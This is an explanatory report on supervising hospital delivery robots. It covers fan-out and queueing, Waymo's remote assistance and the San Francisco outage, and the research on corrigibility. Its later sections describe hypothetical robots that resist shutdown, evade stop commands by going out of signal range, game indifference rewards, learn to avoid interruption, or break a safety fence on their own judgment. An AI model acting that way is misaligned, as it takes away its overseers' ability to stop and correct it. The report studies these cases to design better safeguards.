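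### Testing the arrangement

The hospital can test the robot, the technicians and the exchange between them before relying on the robot to ask for help. The robot should carry no medicine during these tests.

| Test | What the hospital does | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Planted situations | Swaps two locker labels or puts a linen cupboard where a locker used to be | The robot acts without asking |
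| Audit of unasked cases | Checks a random sample of decisions the robot made alone | The robot chose wrongly |
| Deliberately wrong answers | Tells the robot that a blocked corridor is clear, or that a cupboard is the locker | The robot acts on the answer |
| Late answers | Approves a detour, then blocks it before the approval arrives | The robot sets off anyway |
| Known questions | Adds recorded requests with known answers to the technicians' queue | A technician answers wrongly |

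The audit has to include decisions the robot was very confident about, since it would never ask about those. If the hospital checks 300 independent locker choices and finds no mistake, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is about 1 percent. The robot makes 300 deliveries in a little over eight shifts.

The deliberately wrong answers should show which kinds of advice the robot can check. It should reject the claim that the corridor is clear, because its sensors detect the bed, but it may well accept that the cupboard is the locker, because it has no way to tell them apart. Where accepting a wrong answer could cause permanent harm, the hospital needs a separate check, such as a barcode on the locker or a second person's agreement.

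The hospital can use the questions with known answers to measure its technicians' error rate, which it needs to decide when asking is worthwhile. For some of these questions, the right reply should be "none of these", and for others it should be that the picture is unclear. Waymo judges its agents on how correctly and quickly they handle requests. A hospital that measures speed should make sure technicians don't lose out by taking longer over an unclear picture, especially when the robot can wait safely.

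## Working out how many robots one person can supervise

A technician on call spends about 32 minutes of an eight-hour shift helping one delivery robot, so the hospital has good reason to assign her more robots. Engineers call the number of robots one person can keep working at once the fan-out. The basic formula gives a fan-out of 15 here. The practical number is lower because robots sometimes need help at the same time and people take a while to notice and understand each problem.

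### The basic formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from a robot's neglect time, which is how long it works acceptably without human attention. The interaction time is how long a person then takes to get it working well again. A robot therefore takes up a fraction of the person's time equal to the interaction time divided by the sum of the two. Fan-out is 1 divided by that fraction:

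fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) explain the second form in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*. The ratio is the number of other robots the person can help while the first one works alone, and adding 1 counts the first robot. The hospital robot works for 28 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help, so its fan-out is 28/2 + 1 = 15.

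This figure applies only to a technician on call. If she instead has to watch a robot constantly, its neglect time is zero and the fan-out is 1. If she approves every action, the approvals take 72 minutes per robot in a 480-minute shift, so the fan-out is 6.7.

A higher fan-out doesn't always mean more work gets done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time. If the hospital robot needs help after a certain distance, halving its speed doubles its neglect time to 56 minutes. The fan-out rises from 15 to 29, but the 29 robots make no more deliveries than 15 did at full speed.

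For mixed fleets, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to help all the others. Suppose a bed mover works for 10 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of help. The technician can help five delivery robots in those 10 minutes, so by this test she can supervise five alongside the bed mover. The test is stricter than necessary because delivery robots need help less often than the bed mover. If she helped each delivery robot once for every two times she helped the bed mover, she could supervise ten.

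### Why 15 is a ceiling

With 15 robots, the technician would be busy throughout every 30-minute cycle, and requests for help would have to arrive exactly two minutes apart for no robot to wait. Real requests come in clusters, so some robots have to wait.

A simple queue gives a first estimate of the wait. Suppose each robot asks for help at random, once every 30 minutes on average, and answers vary in length around an average of 2 minutes. With *N* robots, requests take up a fraction ρ = *N*/15 of the technician's time, and the average wait before she starts on a request is 2ρ/(1 − ρ) minutes. This is 1 minute with 5 robots, 4 minutes with 10 and 28 minutes with 14. (If every answer took exactly 2 minutes, the waits would be half as long.)

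The simple queue overstates the long waits because it assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate even when many robots are stuck. A stuck robot sends no new requests. The table compares the simple queue with one that accounts for this.

| Robots | Average wait, simple queue | Average wait, allowing for stuck robots | Technician busy | Robots working, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 minute | 0.6 minutes | 33% | 4.6 |
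| 10 | 4 minutes | 2.1 minutes | 62% | 8.7 |
| 14 | 28 minutes | 4.4 minutes | 81% | 11.4 |
| 15 | Grows without limit | 5.2 minutes | 85% | 11.9 |
| 20 | Grows without limit | 11.2 minutes | 97% | 13.6 |

Each extra robot adds less than the one before. Going from 5 robots to 10 adds about four working robots, but going from 15 to 20 adds fewer than two. One technician can't keep more than 14 robots moving, however many the hospital buys.

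The hospital technician would probably start making mistakes before she reached that limit. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. She would pass that level with her twelfth robot.

Sharing robots among technicians shortens the wait. If three technicians share 30 robots and whoever is free takes the next request, the average wait in the simple queue model is 0.9 minutes. If each technician has her own ten robots, the average wait is 4 minutes, because one technician may have a queue while another has nothing to do.

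### Noticing and understanding the problem

The queue calculation assumes that the technician knows about each request as soon as the robot sends it. Cummings and Mitchell divide a robot's waiting time into three parts: waiting in a queue while the person helps other robots, waiting during the interaction while the person works out what to do, and waiting when the person hasn't noticed that it needs help. The second part includes reorientation, the time a person needs to understand one robot's situation after thinking about another's.

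They count the second part as interaction time and add the other two to it:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the hospital technician takes a minute to notice each request, the fan-out falls from 15 to 28/3 + 1, or about 10. With ten robots, each request also waits about 2.1 minutes in the queue, which reduces the result to 6.5. But the queue is shorter with fewer robots, so the hospital has to try different numbers to find the largest one for which the formula's result is at least as high as the number tried. That number is seven. This is a cautious limit, because the formula counts a robot's time in the queue as time the technician spends on it.

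Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits with 12 people, nine of them military officers or cadets. Each person supervised four simulated aircraft that were attacking air defences, using one of four versions of the planning software. Waits averaged 264 seconds when the supervisor hadn't noticed a problem, 82 seconds for interaction and 35 seconds in the queue. Typically, the supervisor who missed a problem had forgotten to send a circling aircraft on to its next task or had let one fly into a dangerous area.

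Including the waits reduced the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 percent. The reduction was 36 percent even with the most automated version, in which the aircraft fired unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds. Reductions of this size would bring the hospital's 15 robots down to between 5 and 10. The percentages are rough because there were only three people per version. A hospital robot that sounds an alarm should get attention sooner than an aircraft circling silently, but an alarm helps only with problems the robot detects.

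### Experiments with several robots

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measured how many robots people could keep moving. In each test, eight people competed for prizes by searching simulated mazes for ten targets. Each person had 18 robots, far more than they could use, and the researchers counted how many were active on average. The robots differed in how they dealt with obstacles.

| What the robot does at an obstacle | Fan-out with 35% obstacles | Fan-out with 22% obstacles |
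|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off and keeps trying | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a way around it | 5.1 | 9.1 |

Removing some of the obstacles nearly doubled the best robot's fan-out, so a number measured on a quiet ward won't hold in a crowded emergency department. The same robot's fan-out fell from 5.1 to 4.0 when the operator used a smaller screen that required scrolling. Higher speeds also reduced fan-out. The robots that bounced off obstacles had a fan-out of 4.4 at the slowest speed and 1.6 at five times that speed.

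Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by leaving robots alone until they stopped making progress. The figures were consistently too high, because people stepped in before that point when they saw a dead end ahead or didn't trust the robot. The hospital's 28 minutes could be too high for the same reason if technicians help robots that haven't asked. The simulated robots never crashed, so people may have trusted them more than they would trust real ones.

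In a field test reported in *MOSAIC*, Oberacker, Richter and colleagues (2026) had one operator supervise five real robots on a simulated lunar prospecting mission. Their software divided the work among the robots according to what each could do. One robot failed completely, but the team finished 82.3 percent of its tasks. The operator's workload was 78.2 percent, which left little room for more robots. If workload rose in proportion to the number of robots, a sixth would bring it to about 94 percent.

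### Deciding which robot gets help first

Olsen and Goodrich compare three ways to choose which waiting robot the person attends to next. Software can present the robots in a fixed rotation, which takes no effort from the person but may leave an urgent case until last. The person can choose from a display of all the robots, but searching it takes longer as the fleet grows. Software can also rank the robots by need, but if it measures need by lack of progress, it may keep sending the person to a robot with a broken wheel that she can't fix.

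Fleet-DAgger, a family of algorithms published in 2022, applies the ranking approach to several people supervising many robots. It scores each robot's need for help and assigns the available people to the robots with the highest scores. The robots then learn from the help, which should reduce later requests.

Ranking requests by urgency can shorten the wait for urgent ones, but only by making the others wait longer. Suppose one request in five from the hospital's ten robots is urgent, and the technician always takes those first, without interrupting an answer she has started. In the simple queue, urgent requests wait 1.5 minutes on average and the others 4.6. The average over all requests is still 4 minutes.

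Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, argue that operators of time-critical systems need software to help them attend to the right task at the right time. But this help can distract them. One version of the software tested by Cummings and Mitchell highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes. People became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they missed aircraft that needed immediate attention. A hospital console should therefore list a robot that is stuck now above one that may get stuck later.

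### Waymo's staffing

Waymo reported in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time, supporting 3,000 vehicles that provided over 400,000 rides a week. That is about 43 vehicles per agent. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 42.3 million seconds of work a week, or at most 106 seconds per ride.

By the basic formula, an agent can support 43 vehicles only if their neglect time is at least 42 times their interaction time. If an answer took 30 seconds, each car would have to drive at least 21 minutes between requests. The cars need less attention than this when they resolve a question themselves before an agent replies.

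The figures don't show how many vehicles were on the road at once. If 1,000 of the 3,000 were parked or charging, each agent had 29 active vehicles. The figures also don't show how many requests the cars sent or how much of the time agents were busy, so the 106 seconds is a limit on the help available for a ride, not an estimate of the help it needed. Cars also send requests when they have no passengers. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half the miles Waymo now drives in California are empty.

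The fleet has grown since February. In October, DiMauro (2026) reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* that Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. At 43 vehicles per agent, it would then need about 470 agents on duty at once. It could need fewer if its cars needed help less often, but a ratio that works on an ordinary day can leave too few agents when many cars need help at once for the same reason.

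### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a human agent before they go.

Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and that they had no notable trouble with the dark traffic lights for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests to its agents rose far above normal, and the agents took longer to reply. Some cars waited at intersections for an answer, which added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

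The 829 cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, an average of nearly two each. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, confused stops with cars when it wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. Waymo says that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, and that more than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself.

The remaining stops still caused serious problems. SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and that at least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

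The total number of dark traffic lights doesn't explain the delays. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. Even if each crossing had taken an agent 30 seconds, 7,000 would have added up to about 58 hours of work, which 70 agents could do in less than an hour. If Waymo had about as many agents in December as in February, the requests came in a short burst, answers took much longer than 30 seconds, or many agents were unavailable. Waymo hasn't published the figures that would settle this. SFCTA reports that at a city hearing in March, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote operators to its operating fleet.

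A power cut breaks the queue calculations' assumption that each robot's requests are independent of the others'. Delays can also spread from one robot to another. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, noted in a post for Stanford CIS that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. Agents who deal with each car separately may not see which one to move first.

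The backlog was worse because the cars depended on an answer. According to Waymo's filing, a car that asks for confirmation at a dark traffic light waits until an agent responds. Waymo says its agents only give advice, which a car can reject, but for this decision the agent was giving approval, so a shortage of agents stopped the car.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The evidence mostly supports him, since the cars could recognize most dark traffic lights and the company could have paused the service sooner. But the rule that cars wait for confirmation was also a design choice. Waymo said it had introduced these checks early in its deployment and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet.

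Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there send fewer requests. Bilal Mahmood, a city supervisor quoted by The Voice of San Francisco, wanted Waymo to expand its staff and be able to call on many more people in an emergency. Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the 2008 study of waiting times, told Insurance Journal that the outage showed a need to regulate remote assistance (*Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). California has since passed a law that, from 2028, will require stronger operator support and allow fines of up to $10,000 when a driverless vehicle obstructs emergency workers for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

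### Setting a number for the hospital

A broken lift could make many of the hospital's robots ask for help at once, as the power cut did with Waymo's cars. If ten robots ask at the same time and each answer takes 2 minutes, the last robot waits 18 minutes and the average wait is 9 minutes, more than four times as long as on an ordinary day. Sharing the robots among several technicians doesn't help here, because with three technicians and 30 stuck robots, the last ones would still wait 18 minutes.

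The hospital should therefore set the number of robots per technician by the longest wait it can accept when all the robots stop at once. If no medicine may wait more than 10 minutes, one technician can supervise six robots, rather than the 15 that the basic formula gives.

The hospital could let one technician supervise more robots if her answer to one robot could serve the whole fleet. When the first robot reports a broken lift, she could mark the lift as closed on the map that all the robots use, and the others would plan another route without asking her. Her mistakes would then be more serious, since closing the wrong lift would misdirect every robot, so the console should ask her to confirm the change. The hospital can test this by closing a lift while the robots carry no medicine and timing how long the last robot takes to move again.

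## Making sure the robot accepts correction

A technician can use an emergency stop to cut power to a robot's motors whatever its software does, but a remote stop command works only if the software carries it out. Engineers can easily program a simple machine to obey such a command. This is harder with robots that make their own plans, because a plan for finishing a delivery could include evading the person who might stop it. This could happen even if nobody programmed in a survival instinct, because a robot can't deliver anything while it is off, and almost any other goal would also give it a reason to stay on.

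### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a robot would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. The game has two players, a person and a robot. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is uncertain what that is. It moves first, and can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off.

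Both players get the same payoff. In the table, *U* is the value of the action to the person, which may be negative.

| Robot's move | If the person would allow the action | If the person would switch the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
| Wait | *U* | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A person who never makes mistakes allows the action only when *U* is positive. A robot that waits therefore gets all the benefit of good actions and avoids the harm of bad ones. Waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever *U* could be either positive or negative. Waiting helps because the person's choice depends on *U*. Lightning could also switch the robot off, but it would be no more likely to strike when the action was bad, so the robot would gain nothing by exposing itself to lightning.

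Suppose the hospital robot can take a detour past the resuscitation room. The detour is worth +10 if the corridor is free (probability 0.7) and −20 if the robot blocks an emergency team (probability 0.3). Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. Waiting for a technician whose answer is wrong with probability *p* is worth 0.7 × 10 × (1 − *p*) − 0.3 × 20 × *p* = 7 − 13*p* on average.

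| | Robot 70% sure the detour is good | Robot 98% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 1 | 9.4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the technician | 7 − 13*p* | 9.8 − 10.2*p* |
| Waiting is best if *p* is below | 0.46 | 0.04 |

When the robot is 70 percent sure, it does better by waiting for the technician even if she is right only 60 percent of the time. When it is 98 percent sure, waiting is better only if she is right more than 96 percent of the time. A robot that was completely certain, rightly or wrongly, would have no reason to wait for anyone who ever made a mistake.

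Real people may not make mistakes at a constant rate, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that they err less often when more is at stake. If the technician blocks 27 percent of good detours but allows only 12 percent of bad ones, waiting is worth about 4.4 to the less certain robot, still far more than acting. They also describe a case where deferring would be wrong. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler can't judge how well it is driving.

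Later work supports the link between uncertainty and deferral. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if people's reasoning is imperfect, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about what they want. The paper advises against building AI systems on models that don't account for uncertainty.

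Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, though. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that artificially raising its uncertainty eventually makes it less useful, and that the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from. A delivery robot that couldn't tell a good corridor from a bad one would keep proposing bad detours for the technician to reject.

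The game also assumes that waiting does no harm. Suppose each request delays the medicine enough to lower the payoff by 1 point. Even with a technician who never makes mistakes, the robot that is 98 percent sure can then expect 8.8 from waiting and 9.4 from acting at once. A hospital that wants someone to check rare but serious risks therefore has to require approval in those cases rather than let the robot decide whether asking is worthwhile.

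### A robot with the wrong objective

The case for deferral depends on the robot having roughly the right objective. Suppose a programmer leaves out a minus sign, so the robot scores blocking the emergency team at +20. The detour's expected score is now 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13. Because the detour scores above zero in every case, the robot counts any refusal as a mistake and has no reason to wait for the technician.

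*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) analyses an error like this. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, while a safe action is worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error and scores the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. The faulty robots always take the risky action, so the person loses 50 in 5 percent of games, which averages to 2.5 per game across all games. Since she can gain at most 2 in any game, she loses on average whatever orders she gives.

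Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because a faulty robot has no reason to obey it. If engineers hard-wire the robot to obey, the person can order the safe action and shut down any robot that does something else. Her payoff is then 1 with nine robots in ten and 0 with the tenth, an average of 0.9. But Carey also shows that this benefit can disappear if the robot can avoid situations in which the command works. A hospital robot, for example, could take a route through a basement with no wireless signal.

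Carey concludes that the shutdown mechanism should be small, simple and separate from the rest of the software, so that engineers can verify it rigorously. The robot should also have no incentive to remove or ignore it, and a small incentive to keep it. Carey thinks designers could meet these conditions within the framework behind the off-switch game, so they could add an independent stop and still keep the robot uncertain about what people want. The hospital can check for an independent stop by giving the robot a wrong map or destination and then sending the stop command. The robot should halt even though its planning software has false information.

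In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues had already warned that uncertainty about goals would not be enough. They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. A corrigible system lets people alter it or switch it off and doesn't deceive or manipulate them. It also repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and makes sure any new system it creates is corrigible too.

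They object that a system can be uncertain about some questions and still be committed to its designers' mistaken framing of them. A system told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be uncertain whether opiates or stimulants work better and try to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

Soares and colleagues also doubt that designers can fix this by adding penalties for deception or for blocking the off switch. A system that still gains from misleading people would have an incentive to find a method the penalty doesn't cover. They compare adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. It is better to build a system that has nothing to gain from deception.

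### Paying a robot to stop

Another approach is to reward the robot for stopping, but the right amount is hard to set. Suppose a completed delivery scores 10 points. If obeying a stop command scores 4, the robot gets 6 fewer points when it is stopped, so it has a reason to prevent that. If obeying scores 15, it has a reason to misbehave until somebody stops it. At exactly 10 it has no reason to do either, but the expected value of a delivery changes during the trip, so the reward would have to change with it.

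Soares and colleagues examined a technique called utility indifference, which makes this adjustment automatically. A robot that obeys a stop command gets whatever score it would have expected if nobody had stopped it. The technique removes the simplest incentives to prevent or provoke a stop, but the researchers found two other problems.

One problem is that the robot has no reason to preserve the stop function in machines it controls. If it wrote the software for a fleet of trolleys, it wouldn't accept even a slight delay to make them obey stop commands.

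The robot can also gain by having someone stop it after bad news. Suppose the lift works half the time, and a delivery scores 10 if the lift works and 0 if it doesn't, so the robot's expected score is 5. If the robot arranges for somebody to press the stop button whenever the lift is broken, only trips with a working lift continue. The formula then credits every trip with 10 points, including those that ended at the broken lift.

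Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid these adjustments by giving the robot a positive reason to allow a stop, which is that it learns from the person's choice. But a robot with a sign error loses that reason, so their approach doesn't replace an independent stop mechanism.

Other proposals change the robot's goal. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) proposes AI systems whose goal is to be shut down. It argues that they need not manipulate people into shutting them down, which was one of Soares and colleagues' worries. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds an explicit shutdown instruction to the game, which the robot can block, trigger itself or leave to the person. The aim is a robot that never blocks or forces a shutdown but otherwise works effectively. "Non-Archimedean" describes values that no amount of something less important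 can outweigh. In a hospital, this could mean that no number of deliveries would justify ignoring a stop command.

Even if a robot has the right incentives, someone has to define what stopping means. Soares and colleagues give the example of a machine constructing a building, where shutting off its heavy equipment at once might endanger people nearby. The hospital has a smaller version of this problem if the technician presses stop while its robot is in a fire doorway, because the stopped robot would block it.

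### When the robot has information the person lacks

The off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and find that a robot may sometimes do better by acting without asking, even if the person reasons perfectly and both want the same result.

In their example, an AI assistant has code for deleting files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the payoff from running the code, and not running it has a payoff of 0.

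| User's system | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant does better by asking only about newer code and running older code without asking, since running older code loses at most 1. The average payoff is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

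Telling the user which type of code it is works better than either policy. She would then approve only the two combinations that work, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, it can always defer without losing anything. This is another reason for the hospital to show the technician the robot's load and sensor readings along with its proposed detour.

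Giving the user only part of the missing information can make the assistant ask for help less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, giving the user a more precise version number had this effect, even though it raised the best average payoff from 1 to 1.33. Letting the assistant send a limited number of messages can also make it defer less often. A hospital that improves its console therefore shouldn't assume the robot will ask for help more often, or that fewer requests mean the console has got worse.

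The calculation doesn't settle whether the robot should act alone. Garber and colleagues point out that a payoff may leave out some of what people care about, so designers may prefer more deferral even if it lowers the score. A hospital might want a pharmacist to approve every exceptional opening of the morphine drawer, even if the robot made slightly better decisions, because the pharmacist can be held accountable. Garber and colleagues also assume a single decision and no penalty for getting human feedback, and they don't know how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

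### Interruptions that teach the wrong lesson

A robot that learns from experience may obey every stop command and still learn to avoid situations where people stop it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Carrying therefore earns 0.5 points on average, less than sorting. The robot learns to stay indoors even in good weather, although its owner considers carrying more important.

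Whether this happens depends partly on the learning method. Orseau and Armstrong compare two standard methods of reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards by trial and error. Both estimate the value of an action from its immediate reward and the value of what comes next. Q-learning assumes the robot will take the best available action next, whereas Sarsa uses the action that actually followed. The table shows both methods applied to the warehouse, ignoring delays.

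| Method | What it assumes after the robot goes outside | Value of going outside | What the robot learns to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The robot carries a box | 1 | Go outside |
| Sarsa | The robot carries a box half the time and shuts down half the time | 0.5 | Stay inside |
| Modified Sarsa | The robot does what it would have chosen without the interruption | 1 | Go outside |

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and their modified version of Sarsa are "safely interruptible", meaning that the robot eventually learns to act as if nobody would interrupt it again. This works only if the software treats an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour. If it instead records the shutdown as a natural result of carrying boxes in the rain, even Q-learning will value carrying at 0.5.

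The proof also requires the robot to try every action in every situation repeatedly. To allow this, the stop button may sometimes have no effect early in training, though it becomes more reliable over time. A hospital couldn't accept an unreliable stop button near patients, so this training should take place in a simulator or an empty building.

Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether engineers can easily make every learning method safe in this way. They are unsure about policy search, which adjusts the robot's behaviour directly. They also note that planned interruptions may need a different solution. If technicians shut the robot down at two every morning, it should plan around this and avoid starting a delivery at 1:55.

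The hospital should watch for this kind of learning because it can look like progress. Suppose technicians often stop the robot on a crowded ward, and it learns to put off deliveries there. Interventions fall, but patients on that ward wait longer for their medicine. Comparing delivery times across wards would reveal the problem.

### Corrections that teach the right one

The warehouse robot should not learn from the interruption, because the rain had nothing to do with how well the robot was working. But people often interrupt a robot because it is doing something wrong, and it should learn from that. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot arm that carries a coffee mug too high above a table. A person pushes the arm down so that the mug won't break if it falls. A conventional robot yields to the push but returns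 to its original height when the person lets go, so she has to keep pushing.

Their method treats the push as evidence about what the person wants. The robot scores possible paths by features such as height above the table, each with a weight. When someone pushes the arm, the software works out the path she seems to want and compares it with the robot's own:

new weight = old weight + *α* × (feature on the person's path − feature on the robot's path)

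Here *α* sets how quickly the robot learns. Suppose *α* is 0.1 and height starts with a weight of 0. The robot's path averages 50 cm above the table, and the person's averages 30 cm. The new weight is 0.1 × (30 − 50) = −2, so each extra centimetre of height lowers a path's score. The robot plans a new path straight away and carries the mug lower for the rest of the movement.

In a user study, people corrected a robot arm that was tilting a cup, moving too high above a table or passing over a laptop. In all three tasks, they pushed the arm with less effort and for less time when it learned from their corrections than when it returned to its original path. The researchers had told participants what the correct movement was, so the study doesn't show how well the method works when people disagree or are unsure what they want.

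The robot can learn only about features that its designers included. If it has no measure of noise, a nurse who keeps pushing it away from sleeping patients may teach it to avoid beds instead. A single push can also be hard to interpret. According to *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021), people often need several related corrections to convey what they want, and a robot loses information if it learns from each one separately.

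People sometimes touch or approach a robot without meaning to correct it. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) mentions nurses who approach a delivery robot to collect medicine and patients who touch one while taking a selfie. A hospital robot that learned from every push would soon learn bad habits in a crowded lobby. It would be safer to let the robot yield to anyone who pushes it but learn only from trained staff, who could press a button to mark a push as a correction. They could mark stop commands in the same way, so that the robot can tell when it was stopped for a mistake and when it was stopped for another reason, such as rain.

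### Orders a robot should refuse

A robot that always obeys is limited by the judgement of whoever gives the orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who sometimes gives orders that don't serve her own preferences. The paper proves that a robot with an accurate model of the person can do better by working out what she wants from her orders than by following each one literally, though it has to disobey some orders to gain this advantage.

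In their simulations, robots whose models left out some of the things people cared about were less obedient than they should have been, and sometimes did worse than robots that obeyed blindly. For example, a porter might send the delivery robot the long way round at night to avoid waking patients. If the robot's model covers only time and battery use, the order looks like a mistake. Robots with extra, irrelevant features in their models erred towards obedience, which did much less harm.

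Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks how often it would have made the same choice using its own model. If its choices often differ from the orders, the robot should keep obeying, because its model is probably missing something. Carey objects that this check would miss some faults. A robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one might record both as the same action, predict every order perfectly during the trial, and then always do the bad one. Milli and colleagues recommend that, for now, robots "err on the side of obedience".

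Trainers teach guide dogs to disobey a command to go forward when a car is coming. Mirsky argues that robots should have a similar ability, called intelligent disobedience. For example, a delivery robot might refuse a porter's command to take a short cut through a corridor where a resuscitation team is working.

1. The robot has standing goals, including keeping out of the way of emergency care.
2. It identifies the porter's immediate aim, which is to get medicine to the ward quickly.
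3. It infers the porter's plan, which is to use the short cut.
4. It checks the plan against both sets of goals and finds a conflict.
5. It suggests another route, asks for clarification or, if necessary, refuses.

What counts as disobedience depends on the robot's autonomy. On Mirsky's scale from L0 to L5, a robot vacuum at L2 might refuse to continue if a small animal is in its path. A surgical robot at L3 might pause a surgeon's stitching when it detects unexpected bleeding. At L4, where the robot works alone within limits, a warehouse robot might break through its fence to remove explosives from a fire.

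The L4 example, the warehouse robot, is much harder to defend than the others because it breaks a limit that people set for safety. If it has misread the situation, nobody may be able to stop it. The guide dog, the vacuum and the surgical robot all refuse to continue, which usually leaves people time to sort out a misunderstanding. ISO's semi-autonomous mode already lets a robot's program override a person's joystick input by braking, but that is also a refusal to move.

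A sensible rule is therefore to let the hospital's robot refuse an order to move but not an order to stop. Wrongly refusing to move would make the medicine late, but wrongly refusing to stop could injure a patient. The fault that made the technician press the button could also be what makes the robot refuse to stop. The hospital can decide on exceptions in advance.

| Order | What the robot should do | Why |
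|---|---|---|
| Go forward, with a patient in the way | Refuse | Waiting is safer than moving |
| Leave medicine in a cupboard whose barcode doesn't match | Refuse and ask for a second person's approval | The medicine could reach the wrong patient |
| Take a longer route for no obvious reason | Obey | The person may know something the robot doesn't |
| Stop in an ordinary corridor | Obey at once | The delay does little harm |
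| Stop in a fire doorway | Move clear of the door, then stop | The door has to close in a fire |

The exception for fire doors should apply only to routine stop commands. The emergency stop should still cut the power wherever the robot is, because someone may be trapped against it.

A second opinion from the robot could also protect against human mistakes, such as the wrong answer about a school bus in Austin. But Mirsky warns that people could exploit a robot's ability to disobey to get past its safeguards, so it needs another layer of protection. Mirsky recommends starting with settings where the robot and the people share the same goals, defining clearly where the robot may act on its own, and leaving ultimate control with human designers. With these conditions, the proposal is closer to Milli and colleagues' advice than the word "disobedience" suggests.

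A trip on which the robot rejects an order and finishes by itself still counts as fully autonomous, so a robot that ignores its supervisor could have a perfect autonomy record. The hospital should log the orders the robot refused as well as those it followed.

### When there is nobody to defer to

When the control room is empty, waiting for an answer is no longer useful, so the robot in the off-switch game must choose between acting and switching itself off. The robot that is 70 percent sure of its detour averages 1 point by acting and 0 by switching off, so it acts, and it blocks the emergency team three times in ten. With a perfectly reliable technician, it would average 7 points and never block the team.

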